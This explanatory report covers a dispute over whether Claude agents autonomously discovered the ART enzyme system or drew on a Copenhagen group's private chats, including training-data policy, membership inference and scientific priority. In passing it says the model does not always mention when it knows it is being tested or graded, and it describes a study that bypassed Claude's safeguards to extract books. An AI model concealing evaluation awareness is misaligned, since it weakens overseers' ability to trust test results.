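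Biologists don't always wait for all four answers before calling something a discovery. In 2025 Feng Zhang's team reported TIGR-Tas, a family of RNA-guided systems that also occur in viruses. According to MIT News, the search began with the part of a CRISPR protein that holds its RNA guide, and the team then showed that the new proteins can find DNA that matches their own guides. MIT called this a discovery in *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies*, while the team was still investigating what the systems do for the viruses. So a system can reasonably count as discovered when its natural role is unknown, if someone has shown how it works. ART doesn't meet that standard either, but it is closer than it was in September.

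### How credit fell in the history of CRISPR

Anthropic chose CRISPR as its comparison, but Harrington's side can cite the same history in its favor. Getting from the first observation of the repeats to a programmable tool took 25 years, and different people did the main steps.

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University were sequencing a gene called *iap* in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Just beyond it they found five nearly identical stretches of 29 DNA letters, separated by spacers of 32. Ishino gets the credit for seeing these repeats first, though the paper described them at the end and said that their biological significance was unknown.

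Francisco Mojica, of the University of Alicante in Spain, found similar repeats in salt-loving microbes in the early 1990s and later in many other species. He coined the name CRISPR, which Ruud Jansen's group in the Netherlands first used in print in 2002. The group also described the *cas* genes that sit beside the repeats. That same year, other researchers found that the microbe *Archaeoglobus fulgidus* copies its array into short RNAs.

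Good scientists inferred the wrong function from the pattern alone. Mojica first suggested that the repeats help a cell divide its DNA between daughter cells. In 2002, Kira Makarova, Eugene Koonin and colleagues proposed that the neighbouring genes formed a DNA repair system. Both ideas were reasonable at the time, and the idea that ART's RNAs direct its enzyme could also turn out to be wrong.

Mojica found that many of the spacers matched the DNA of phages and other invaders, and inferred that CRISPR was an immune system. He published this in 2005, and two groups in France independently reported similar matches the same year. Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues, most of them at the food-ingredients company Danisco, proved the immune function experimentally in 2007. They exposed a yoghurt bacterium to phages and found that the survivors had added pieces of phage DNA to their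 arrays. When the researchers inserted or deleted spacers, the bacteria gained or lost resistance to the matching phages.

In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed that the CRISPR protein Cas9 cuts DNA wherever a chosen RNA directs it. Virginijus Šikšnys's group in Lithuania had reached much the same result but published it later. In 2013 Zhang's group and George Church's group each reported editing human cells with Cas9.

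Nover notes in *CRISPR gets an AI upgrade* that two scientists won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for CRISPR gene editing. They were Doudna and Charpentier. Mojica, who linked the repeats to immunity, also received major recognition when he shared the 2017 Albany Medical Center Prize with Doudna, Charpentier, Zhang and Luciano Marraffini. Ishino won neither prize. Popular credit can favour the toolmakers even more heavily. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes Doudna as "best known for co-inventing the CRISPR system", although bacteria had the system long before anyone studied it.

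This history mostly supports Harrington. The biggest rewards went to people who explained CRISPR or made it useful, while those who first saw the repeats got citations in the introductions of other people's papers. But the Nobel is a poor guide to who discovered a natural system, because at most three people can share it and the committee gave this one for "the development of a method for genome editing". It is still correct to say that Ishino's group discovered the repeats.

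On the same scale, ART is roughly where CRISPR was in 2002. Biologists have an array, genes that go with it and a set of short RNAs, and thanks to Ginkgo they know that the enzyme works. They have nothing like the 2005 clue about what the system is for. If credit for ART is assigned as it was for CRISPR, Anthropic and Mestre are disputing the least rewarded step, and a third group could still get most of the recognition.

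### The case for counting the noticing

Without the repeats reported in 1987, Mojica might have had nothing to explain, or the explanation might have come years later. Anthropic makes this argument at the start of its announcement, writing that many important discoveries "started with a scientist noticing something odd". This is a good reason to value the agents' work but a weaker reason to call it a discovery, since in each of the company's examples somebody also had to realise what the odd thing could do.

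O'Donnell accepts part of the case. He considers narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring to be legitimate scientific work, and he finds it notable that a general-purpose chatbot did it, however one divides the credit between the chatbot and its supervisors. A laboratory can test only a few systems, so a poor choice at this stage can waste months. Harrington's phrase "easy part" describes a specialist happening to notice a single cluster better than it describes a search on this scale.

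Computational biologists also often publish patterns without experiments. Robison did not criticise Anthropic for lacking experimental data, and points out that many of his own academic papers were purely computational. His first contained over 400 observations across a similar number of bacteria, far too many to test easily. Zhang co-authored a 2023 paper in *Science* that reported 188 previously unknown gene modules linked to CRISPR, only a few of which the team studied in the laboratory. In a news report reposted by Portside, he said that such an analysis lets scientists "both study biology and also potentially find useful things". If biologists call those finds discoveries, refusing to call ART one merely because an AI agent spotted it would be inconsistent.

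The philosophers Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, offer a way to apply one standard to both. On their account, discovery depends on success in dealing with a gap in knowledge, and a discoverer doesn't need particular mental capacities, such as awareness of its own reasoning. The useful question about ART is then which gap the agents closed. They found out what sits beside the enzyme, but not what the system does.

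That is enough to justify "Claude discovers an unusual array of repeats", but Anthropic wrote in its headline that Claude discovered "a novel enzyme system", which suggests a new enzyme with a known function. Yoon and colleagues put it better at the end of their abstract, writing that language models can "initiate biological discoveries", a claim Harrington could probably agree with.

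## How the press came to call it a stolen discovery

Newspapers first used Anthropic's own verb, "discovers". On 16 October 2026, 23 days after the announcement, the Turkish newspaper Sabah used the phrase "stolen scientific discovery" in a headline. Mestre had objected in the meantime, but nobody had produced evidence of a theft.

### The first reports

The French news agency AFP published a story on the day of the announcement, which CR Hoy ran in Costa Rica as *Anthropic presenta descubrimientos biológicos impulsados por IA* (2026). The headline refers to several "biological discoveries", but there was only one. The text was more cautious, reporting that Anthropic had promoted the find as proof that AI can speed up basic research. Two days later, an AFP story in Paraguay, ABC Color's *Anthropic presenta un nuevo sistema enzimático descubierto con ayuda de su IA* (2026), was more careful.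 Its headline describes Claude only as a helper, and its summary notes that independent scientists had not yet reviewed the find.

IFLScience's *Anthropic Says Its AI Has Discovered A CRISPR-Like Enzyme System* (2026) attributed the claim to the company, and the second half of the headline described the company's uncertainty about how the system works. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*, in India's Free Press Journal, made a much stronger claim. Its full headline said ART "could rewrite the future of gene editing", while according to the summary the system's role and applications are still under investigation. The headline and article differed nearly as much as Sabah's did three weeks later, and the difference favoured Anthropic.

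Anadolu's English-language report, which ran in The Express Tribune as *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), includes the main cautions, that the system's function is unknown and that the enzyme was already known. It also covers the laboratory's biosafety levels. It doesn't discuss what users tell Claude, but there was little reason to, since Anthropic hadn't raised the subject and Mestre's objection didn't appear until the next day.

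Some coverage still credited the AI after he had spoken. On 29 September, Smithsonian magazine published *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026), with a summary that called the find a major advancement because the AI had made it "mostly on its own". Amodei had similarly credited the find "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude, according to Bot Mutiny. The New York Times had questioned that view two days before the Smithsonian article.

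### Four charges in one word

"Stolen" can stand for at least four different charges: copying, training without consent, failure to cite, and overclaiming.

Copying would mean that the agents, or someone at Anthropic, got the discovery from the Copenhagen group's material and the company then presented it as new. Showing this would take evidence that the group's material reached the search and influenced it, not just that the two findings match.

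The complaint about training without consent concerns how Anthropic builds its models. If the company had trained Claude on the group's chats without permission, that would be wrong even if Claude had learned nothing about phages from them. The relevant evidence is Anthropic's training records and the privacy settings on the group's accounts, since a user who had knowingly agreed to training would have a much weaker complaint.

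Failure to cite requires an earlier work that Anthropic's scientists left out and should have known about, and Mestre's group had published none.

The charge of overclaiming is that Anthropic made the discovery sound newer, or more the AI's own work, than it was. A company can do that without taking anything from anyone. This charge is the easiest to check because the announcement and the technical report are public.

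### From a question to an accusation

The New York Times story was mainly about overclaiming. The Irish Times ran it under a headline asking whether Anthropic's AI had "really" made a discovery "on its own". The question is well put, because the answer would be no if Claude had drawn on the group's work or if Anthropic's biologists had given it a lot of help. According to the photo caption, the Copenhagen expert said that the group had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. The story also touched on training without consent, reporting Mestre's worry and Anthropic's denial. Its only evidence of copying was that the finding matched the group's work and that Claude had had an opportunity to copy it.

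On 28 September Anadolu Ajansı ran a headline in which the biologist suspects that he trained the AI. The article supports this training charge reasonably well, since it includes both Mestre's worry and the company's denial. Its opening sentence goes a little further, to a suspicion that the discovery used his work. In Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's article, Mestre only "wondered" whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations.

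The Indian news site ThePrint introduced the idea of theft. The web address of its article, which Bot Mutiny links to, contains the question of whether Claude discovered a new enzyme or "stole" a biologist's work, followed by the words "Anthropic responds". A third possibility is that Claude found the array independently, but after Mestre's group had. Bot Mutiny also took from the article Amodei's remark that the system's usefulness, if any, is unclear. That remark is relevant to whether Anthropic overclaimed, and slightly favours Anthropic on that point, but it isn't relevant to whether Claude copied.

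On 30 September, elDiario.es published an article by Martínez Ron under a headline saying that a Spanish biologist "also" suspects that AI has robbed him of his ideas. "Suspects" is fair, since Mestre had raised a possibility. "Robbed" is harsher, and it isn't part of the headline's quotation from Mestre, which is about leaving Claude and looking for alternatives. The word "also" presents him as one of several people with such a complaint. That might make readers more likely to believe him, though other people's complaints are not evidence about this enzyme. The article's summary adds that he shared the data with Claude, which shows that copying and training were possible, but not that either happened.

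Two opinion columnists wrote as if they knew who had seen the array first. In *Claude descubre América*, a column for elDiario.es's Canary Islands edition, Arozena (2026) compared the find to discovering America, and joked that Silicon Valley has always had a gift for discovering what already existed and charging a subscription for it, and that it invented the taxi and called it Uber. The comparison is about overclaiming and would work even if no data had leaked, because people already lived in America when it was "discovered". It does assume that other biologists had seen the repeats first, which a joke can't establish. The title of Manney's column for PJ Media presented the opposite view, that an AI had found something humans had missed.

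The headline of Hunt's CNN story of 8 October used the safer word "controversy", which was accurate but left out what people disagreed about. By Recul's account, Mestre told CNN that he wasn't claiming, and couldn't demonstrate, that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search owed much more to earlier science and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. So eight days before Sabah's headline, Mestre himself considered overclaiming more likely than copying. The outside scientists Recul quotes also mostly discuss how significant the find is and how much of it was Claude's work, rather than where Claude might have got it.

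Perfil, in Argentina, was more restrained on the same day. It reported in its headline that Claude had found a structure "of unknown function", and mentioned the dispute with researchers who had studied the structure since 2022 in the summary underneath.

### The Sabah article

Sabah's article of 16 October has a headline, a short introduction, and a longer text credited to AA (Anadolu Ajansı). The headline carries the allegation of a "stolen scientific discovery" and the news that Mestre has risen up against Anthropic, and it ends in an exclamation mark. In the introduction, Sabah describes a major copyright and ethics crisis and says Mestre has implied that Claude accessed his unpublished data and copied his research.

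In the agency text below, Mestre is much less sure. He can't say for certain whether Claude used his unpublished research. His main complaint is about the label "autonomous", and it doesn't depend on anyone having copied anything.

The introduction has some basis in the same text, where Mestre says his group's work may have guided Claude to the result. An editor could reasonably call that an implication. But the introduction uses "copied" instead of "may have guided" and omits Mestre's statement that he doesn't know.

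There is even less basis for the word "copyright." Copyright protects the wording of a text or the code of a program, but not a fact, such as the presence of repeats beside a gene. Copyright could be relevant if Anthropic had trained Claude on the group's drafts or printed passages from them. In his answers about the find, Mestre makes no copyright complaint.

In its own headline on the interview, Anadolu described Mestre as sceptical of the "autonomous discovery" label and didn't mention theft. A subheading in Sabah's version, about his caution towards the same label, closely matches that headline. The word "stolen" in Sabah's headline is therefore the newspaper's choice. The phrase "copyright and ethics crisis" is probably Sabah's too, because it appears in the introduction, above the agency's initials.

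Anadolu may still have supplied the idea. The fourth paragraph under its initials includes a remark that the affair raises the question of whether AI, which trains itself on human labour, may have committed "theft". The remark isn't attributed to Mestre or anyone else, and it is more about AI in general than about ART. An editor at Sabah could have added it, but it more likely came from the agency. If so, Sabah turned the agency's passing question into an allegation and put it in a headline, where readers would naturally assume that Mestre had made it.

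Most of the article's evidence concerns overclaiming. Mestre explains why he thinks people had already narrowed the problem for Claude. On copying, he describes the match and what Claude could read, but this adds nothing to the charge beyond what the New York Times had reported. The article does not address a failure to cite, and it discusses consent only through proposals for the future.

### Whether "stolen" was a fair word

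Calling the discovery stolen went beyond what anyone knew. Bot Mutiny ended its review on 3 October with a list of what the reporting did not establish, including who found ART first and how Claude came to flag it. Mestre's October interviews didn't settle either point. The word "stolen" presupposes an answer to both, since a discovery can be stolen only from someone who has already made it.

The word also didn't help Mestre, because it ties him to the charge he is least able to prove, which he told CNN he wasn't making in its strongest form. If that charge fails, readers may also dismiss the rest of his complaint, including the part about overclaiming, which they could check for themselves.

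The framing can be defended because it drew attention to consent. Anthropic did not raise the subject in its announcement, and it made its denials about training and access in response to Mestre. Scientists who give a chatbot their unpublished drafts have good reason to ask what happens to those drafts, even if they turn out to have nothing to do with ART. Readers can see why this matters to scientists more quickly from the word "stolen" than from "training on user transcripts".

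Later in its article, Sabah also reported some fairly specific proposals from Mestre. He wants AI companies to have transparent policies on keeping data, and to ask for explicit consent instead of relying on unclear default settings. He wants a clear separation between what a model reads while answering a question and what the company trains it on. He also wants researchers to have auditable control over which connected services an AI agent can reach.

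Still, Mestre and the New York Times deserve most of the credit for raising the question of consent. Anadolu Ajansı had already printed Anthropic's denial on 28 September, before the elDiario.es and Sabah headlines appeared. Those headlines may well have brought the question to more people in Spain and Turkey, though it's hard to know how many of them read as far as the proposals. Recul's headline, published the same day as Sabah's, did not call the discovery stolen. It described a DNA pattern "that a researcher says he saw first", which is accurate, but someone who read only the headline would not learn that there was a question about consent.

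## Whether private conversations could have shaped the result

Mestre's unpublished work could have helped Claude find ART in three ways. Anthropic could have trained the model on the Copenhagen group's conversations. The agents could have read those conversations, or the files connected to them, during the search. An Anthropic employee could have read them and steered the agents. Alternatively, Claude could have learned enough from already public papers and talks, in which case nobody broke a confidence.

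### Anthropic's rules on training

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 28 August, asked people on the Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether the company could train on their chats. They had until 8 October, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic had previously trained only on the chats of users who had switched the setting on, but it could now train on those of anyone who hadn't switched it off, as Wheeler (2025) noted in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to the terms of online services.

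Anthropic keeps a conversation for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't change models the company has already trained.

The 2025 change covered new chats and any old ones the user resumed. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), a help page from March, lists "the entire related conversation" among the data the company may use. So a biologist who reopened a chat from early 2025 to ask one more question would seem to have made the whole chat available.

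Anthropic may train on some conversations even when the user has switched training off. When a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after separating it from the user's identity. One click on a helpful answer about phage repeats would have made that conversation available for training. Anthropic may also use chats that it flags for safety review, but it says it does this to better enforce its usage rules, so a flagged chat is less likely to have ended up in the training data for a general model. Incognito chats stay out of training even if the user has allowed it.

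Under a separate rule, Anthropic excludes the "raw content" of connectors from training, so Claude could have opened a draft in Mestre's Google Drive without the draft becoming training data. But anything a user copies from a connected file into the chat can be used for training. The rule is less clear about Claude's own answers. If Claude summarised a Slack thread about the repeats, the summary was part of the conversation, and the exclusion may not have covered it.

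Business customers have different terms. The 2025 change did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Education, Claude for Government or the API, which other programs use to call the model.

### Which rules applied to Mestre

The kind of account Mestre had therefore matters a great deal, but it is still unclear. Recul, relaying CNN, mentions a private Claude account but not its plan or training setting. "Private" suggests his own consumer plan, though it could just mean that other people couldn't see into the account. His colleagues also used Claude, and each may have had a separate account with its own setting. If even one of them left training on, the team's work could have entered the training data.

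By Mestre's account, the group knew of the repeats by September 2025, so its first chats about them could have taken place before or after the policy change. If nobody in the group had opted in under the old rules or clicked a feedback button, but someone left the new setting on, the earliest chats Anthropic could have trained on would be those that person started or resumed after 28 August 2025.

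The agents ran on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes that model's training and testing, came out on 9 June. It gives no cutoff date for the training data, but the data must be older than the release. Any chat that could have entered the training data therefore took place within a period of at most a little over nine months, less the time the company needed to prepare the data and train on it. That period is short compared with the three years for which the group had used Claude, but easily long enough for someone to have drafted a manuscript about the repeats.

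### The denial beside the rules

Anthropic denied that Claude had trained on any user transcripts, which is a broader claim than saying that it follows its privacy settings. If the denial is true of Mythos 5, Mestre's plan and settings don't matter.

The system card is consistent with the denial. It lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text that other models generated), but not users' chats. The omission is stronger evidence because Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did list data from users who had opted in. Still, "private datasets" could cover many things, and a short list is weaker evidence than an inspection of the data would be.

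The denial is puzzling because in August 2025 the company told users that their chats would help future Claude models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning. Ten months later it released its most capable model, apparently without using any of them. It may have kept the chats for other purposes or for later models. Or "transcripts" in the statement may mean only raw chats, and not data that the company derived from them.

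Information from private conversations could also have reached Mythos 5 through synthetic data. If Anthropic trained an earlier Claude on chats from users who allowed it, and that model then wrote some of Mythos 5's training text, Mythos 5 could have learned something from a chat without training on the transcript. This is very unlikely for a fact as obscure as the repeats, because the earlier model would have had to learn the fact and then happen to write about it. But an auditor who searched only for transcripts would miss it.

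Anthropic's denial makes training on Mestre's chats considerably less likely than the rules alone would suggest. The company has the records, and a false denial would be expensive if a court or regulator later obtained them.

### Whether Claude would have learned much from the chats

Even if the chats were in the training data, Mythos 5 might have learned little from them. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) found that models answered factual questions much better when many training documents mentioned the relevant facts. An unpublished observation from one laboratory would appear in very few documents. Anthropic also removes duplicates from its training data, which would reduce the number of repeated drafts of the same manuscript.

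On the other hand, Mestre's conversations could have influenced the model even if it couldn't reproduce any of his sentences. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi, Betley and colleagues, 2024) further trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris, though no training example had done so. Similarly, a model might pick up a slight tendency to flag repeats beside a phage enzyme as interesting without being able to identify the tendency's source. However, that experiment used many examples of a single pattern, and a few chats among trillions of words are a much weaker signal.

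### Reading the conversations during the search

A model can also use information it never trained on if that information is in its context while it works. For that, an agent would have needed access to Mestre's account or to a shared store containing his chats. Claude's memory feature draws on earlier chats within one account, and a connector works only after its owner has authorised it, so neither should give an agent in San Francisco access to a Slack workspace in Copenhagen.

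In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. But a bug like that exposes fragments to more or less random people. It would be a remarkable coincidence if one had exposed this group's notes to the one project that could use them.

This route is also the easiest to check, because an agent's log shows when it fetches a file. According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report gives a total of 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens (words or parts of words). That is too much to read quickly, but a computer could search it in a few minutes for "jumbotron", Mestre's name and any file from outside the project. If Yoon and colleagues released the complete logs, outsiders could run that search themselves.

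The logs would be less useful for checking what the model learned in training, because an agent that had absorbed a hint might follow it without mentioning it. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5 doesn't always say so when it is aware that someone is testing or grading it. A transcript that never mentions Copenhagen is therefore good evidence that the agent fetched nothing from there, but only weak evidence that the model had learned nothing from there.

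### Employees reading the conversations

The third route requires that an employee with access to the chats passed the idea to the biology group. Anthropic's denial covers only its molecular biologists, and somebody must have access to at least some chats, since Anthropic reviews flagged ones for safety. But a reviewer would have had to notice a promising enzyme in a conversation about something else and then tell a colleague in another department.

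The breadth of the search is also evidence against a tip. Anyone who had read about the jumbotrons could have gone straight to reverse transcriptases in jumbo phages. Instead, the agents surveyed these enzymes across the whole database, and ART was one of about 20 systems they wrote up. Someone could have designed a broad search to hide a tip, but that would be deliberate theft, which Mestre doesn't allege.

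He does point out that the brief had already narrowed the search by telling Claude to look at RTs. Yoon and colleagues give an ordinary reason for that choice, which is that RTs are widespread and already used in laboratory methods from copying RNA to engineering genomes. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted, in remarks that Recul relays, that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. People with that background were in a position to know how useful RTs are, and hardly needed a stranger's chats to think of them.

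### What anyone could have learned in public

Claude very probably learned something from Mestre, because he has published on bacterial RTs for years. In a 2020 paper in *Nucleic Acids Research*, Mestre and colleagues classified retrons, bacterial systems in which an RT copies part of a neighbouring non-coding RNA, and described them as having three parts, an RT, an RNA and an additional protein. In 2022 they published *UG/Abi*, a catalogue that sorted another large set of RTs into 42 groups, most of which had predicted partner genes. They found one of the systems in viruses from the human gut.

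Both papers could have been useful without mentioning the ART array. A model could learn from them that an unfamiliar RT often has a partner and an RNA nearby, and that phages can carry such systems. This helps explain why an agent would look at the DNA beside the enzyme, which is a routine step. Sharifi and Ye (2021), in *Identification and classification of reverse transcriptases in bacterial genomes and metagenomes*, built a tool that finds RTs and reports the genes around each of them. They ran it on all complete and draft bacterial genomes and released the results as a collection for others to explore.

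The interest in repeats also has a public source. In October 2024, Wilkinson and colleagues published a paper on DRT2, the bacterial system whose RT makes tandem repeats. After reading it, a human or a model would have good reason to look closely at an RT with repeats beside it.

Talks are harder to trace. If Mestre or a colleague presented the repeats at a conference, Anthropic's web crawler could have collected an abstract posted online. The agent that found ART also looked for earlier papers, so it could have found an abstract then, though it had already seen the array by that point. If many people know about these systems, as Shipman remarked, it is more plausible that some trace was public, and one of Anthropic's own biologists could have heard about them from another scientist. In either case "autonomous discovery" would be a worse description, but not because of Mestre's private conversations.

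### Why questioning the model proves little

The obvious experiment is to ask Claude what it knows about jumbotrons. The first difficulty is that few people can question the right model. Anthropic gives only a small number of vetted partners access to Mythos 5. The public version, Fable 5, has the same underlying weights (the numbers set during training), but adds safeguards that biology and some other subjects can trigger. In the company's apps, a question that triggers them goes to an older model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 came out. A phage biologist who asked about RTs could easily end up questioning a model that had no part in the search, although the app does tell the user when it switches.

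A model's account of its own training is also poor evidence. The model has no list of its sources to check against, and it may generate a plausible but unfounded answer. If it has web access, its answer could come from the newspaper stories about Mestre rather than from its training.

A model can reveal that it was trained on a text by reproducing it. Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to output entire books almost word for word. Famous books appear in training data many times, in full and in quotation, while a draft dissertation would appear once or a few times. Failing to extract the dissertation would therefore be only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

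More sensitive methods, called membership inference, test statistically whether a particular text was in the training data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text it was trained on. A passage that it predicts unusually well may therefore have been in the training data. But a model also predicts conventional prose well, and the methods section of a biology draft is very conventional.

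The results on large models have been weak. Duan, Suri, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the usual tests barely beat guessing. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did better by training many comparison models with and without particular texts, but in realistic settings their tests still scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mestre can't use this method because he can't train comparison versions of Mythos 5.

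The computer scientist Jie Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. A test can count as proof only if its false alarm rate is known, meaning how often it would flag a model that was never trained on the text. Measuring that rate requires a copy of the same model trained without the text, which an outsider cannot get. Researchers have tried comparing the suspect text with texts written after the model's training ended, but newer texts differ in subject and vocabulary, so the test may only be detecting when the texts were written.

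Zhang and colleagues allow some exceptions. One is the reproduction of a long passage that the model could hardly have produced by chance. Another is a canary, a string that a document's owner picks at random from a large set and plants in the document in advance. The owner later checks whether the model assigns it a higher probability than the unused strings. Nobody has reported that the Copenhagen group planted a canary.

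The group's private nickname, "jumbotron", is the closest thing to a marker that would show whether its conversations reached the model. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, before any newspaper had printed the word in this sense. If the model connected it with jumbo phage RTs with web access off, that would be worth explaining. It wouldn't be conclusive, because "jumbo phage" and "retron" combine easily into "jumbotron", and a model could make the connection without having seen the nickname. Asking some models from 2024 the same question would show how often that happens.

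### How much the discovery itself counts as evidence

Someone who is unsure whether there was a leak can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much the match between ART and the jumbotrons should change their estimate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that before the search there was a 5% chance that the group's knowledge of the repeats had reached the model in a usable form, and that a search with that help would find ART 90% of the time.

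The answer then depends on how likely an unaided search is to find the system. If that chance is 30%, the probability of a leak followed by a find is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the probability of a find without a leak is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. Given a find, the probability that there was a leak is therefore 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.285), or about 14%. If an unaided search would succeed only 1% of the time, that probability rises to about 83%.

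| Chance that an unaided search finds ART | Chance of a leak, given that Claude found ART |
|---|---|
| 30% | 14% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 83% |

The result also depends on the starting figure, which should be the chance that this particular information reached this particular model. This is much smaller than the chance that Anthropic trained on somebody's chats, and anyone who believes the company's denial should start below 5%. Starting at 1% lowers the results for the top and bottom rows to about 3% and 48%. The 90% is also generous, given how little a model learns from rare text. If a leak would have raised the chance of success only from 30% to 35%, finding ART would hardly be evidence of a leak, and the 5% would rise only to about 6%.

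The main question, then, is how easy the pattern is to find without a hint, and there are several reasons to think it is fairly easy. The agents went through about 200,000 RT clusters, so they were likely to come across the enzyme. The array is long and regular enough that one of them noticed it in raw DNA. The Copenhagen group found it without Claude's help, as far as anyone has said, and Shipman suggests that others did too.

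There are also reasons to doubt it. An agent found ART during a side investigation, and a slightly different run might have missed it. No one had published the array, although catalogues of RTs had been available for years. Some of the specialists who knew about it may have heard of it from each other, so there may have been fewer independent finds than Shipman's remark suggests.

Given all this, an unaided success rate as low as 1% seems unlikely, and a rate above 10% seems more likely. A leak would then be possible but less likely than not, even before counting Anthropic's denial. The rate is a guess, though, and someone could measure it.

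### Tests that could settle it

Mestre can answer part of the question himself. EU data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, normally within a month of asking. He and his colleagues could request their chats, their feedback and the history of their training settings. If every relevant account had training off and nobody had clicked a feedback button, Anthropic's rules would have kept the chats out of training. The request wouldn't show whether the company had followed those rules.

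That would require someone independent to examine the training records. The group could give an auditor, in confidence, its account names and some distinctive strings: "jumbotron", the identifiers of the phage genomes and some sentences from the drafts. The auditor would search all the data used to train Mythos 5, including the synthetic data and the feedback, and check who had opened the group's chats. A thorough search that found nothing would come close to ruling out both training on the chats and snooping. A match in the training data would show that the information was included, but not that it contributed to the result.

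Repeated runs would address that last point. Anthropic could turn off web access and give the same brief and database to a model whose training data ended before the group first mentioned the repeats to Claude. If the model found the array, the hint was unnecessary. Even ten runs would be informative. All ten would fail about 3% of the time if the true success rate were 30%, and about 90% of the time if it were 1%. Two or more successes would be very unlikely at a rate of 1%.

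Failures would be harder to interpret, because an older model is also weaker and might miss the array for that reason. A strong model from another company would be a useful second comparison if its training ended before 23 September 2026 and the group hadn't discussed the repeats with that company's chatbot. To run that test, biologists would need only the exact prompt and the database from Anthropic.

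## Whether unpublished work gives priority

Even if an audit cleared Anthropic of any leak, Mestre's group might still have seen the array well before Claude did. Under the ordinary rules of science, that would earn the group little credit, because priority goes to whoever publishes first.

### Why publication usually decides

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard explanation of why priority depends on publication in "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" (1957). Scientists who publish a finding can't charge others for using it or stop them from building on it. They keep only the recognition for having found it, and colleagues can recognise only what they have seen. So scientists have to disclose a finding to get credit for it, and the reward for being first leads them to do so. If unpublished work earned the same credit, a group could keep a result to itself for years and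 claim it when somebody else announced it.

A team that publishes second also can't convincingly show that it would have finished without help from the first paper, a point Hill and Stein (2025) take from the economists Dasgupta and David in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. The Copenhagen group now has this problem with anything it writes about ART, unless it can produce older records.

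In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) lists harms of the priority system: secrecy early in a project, bitter disputes, and premature papers meant to stake a claim. The ART case may involve some of each, though Anthropic also had commercial reasons to announce early.

Merton thought it was normal for scientists to make the same discovery independently. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to have only one discoverer. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries and found that 92% of those made before 1700 led to a serious fight over priority, compared with 33% of those made in the first half of the twentieth century. Merton tentatively suggested that as their fields grew, scientists had learned to expect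 others to make the same discoveries. On this view, it is not strange for two groups to notice the same repeats within a year or so. The second discovery can even be useful, since it helps confirm the first and makes it harder to overlook.

Unpublished work occasionally wins a share of the credit. In June 1858 Charles Darwin received an essay from Alfred Russel Wallace that set out natural selection, an idea Darwin had worked on for about twenty years but not published. In letters to the geologist Charles Lyell, quoted by Merton, Darwin complained that it seemed hard to lose his "priority of many years' standing", then a few days later called it "miserable in me to care at all about priority". Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker arranged a joint reading of both men's work at the Linnean Society in London on 1 July. Darwin's share included part of an 1844 essay, which Hooker had read years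 before, and part of an 1857 letter to an American botanist.

Darwin had dated documents that other people had seen, and Wallace had not yet published. Mestre may have such documents, but Anthropic published before he spoke up.

Vale and Hyman, in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, divide priority into disclosure, when a scientist releases a finding to the world, and validation, when other scientists judge whether it is right and important. Anthropic disclosed the array and the partner gene on 23 September 2026, or on 11 October if only the bioRxiv posting counts. Validation has barely begun, though Ginkgo's tests of the enzymes are a start. Under the publication rule, Anthropic therefore has priority for the array, but anyone, including the Copenhagen group, could still gain priority for the system's function.

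### What coming second costs

Scientists are "scooped" when another group publishes their result first. Hill and Stein measured how much this harms scientists in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require researchers to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the structure hidden from everyone else until its release, usually two to six months later.

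This delay lets an outsider identify races. If two teams deposit the same or a very similar protein before the archive releases either structure, neither can have copied the other's from the archive. The team with the earlier release wins. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

Hill and Stein then compared winners with losers. Winning depends heavily on chance, since a failed experiment or a slow reviewer can delay a team by months. But winners came somewhat more often from highly ranked universities, so Hill and Stein adjusted for the teams' characteristics. The figures below for losers are the winners' averages with Hill and Stein's estimated penalties applied.

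| Outcome | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Published the project | 88% | 85% |
| Published in a top-10 journal | 32% | 26% |
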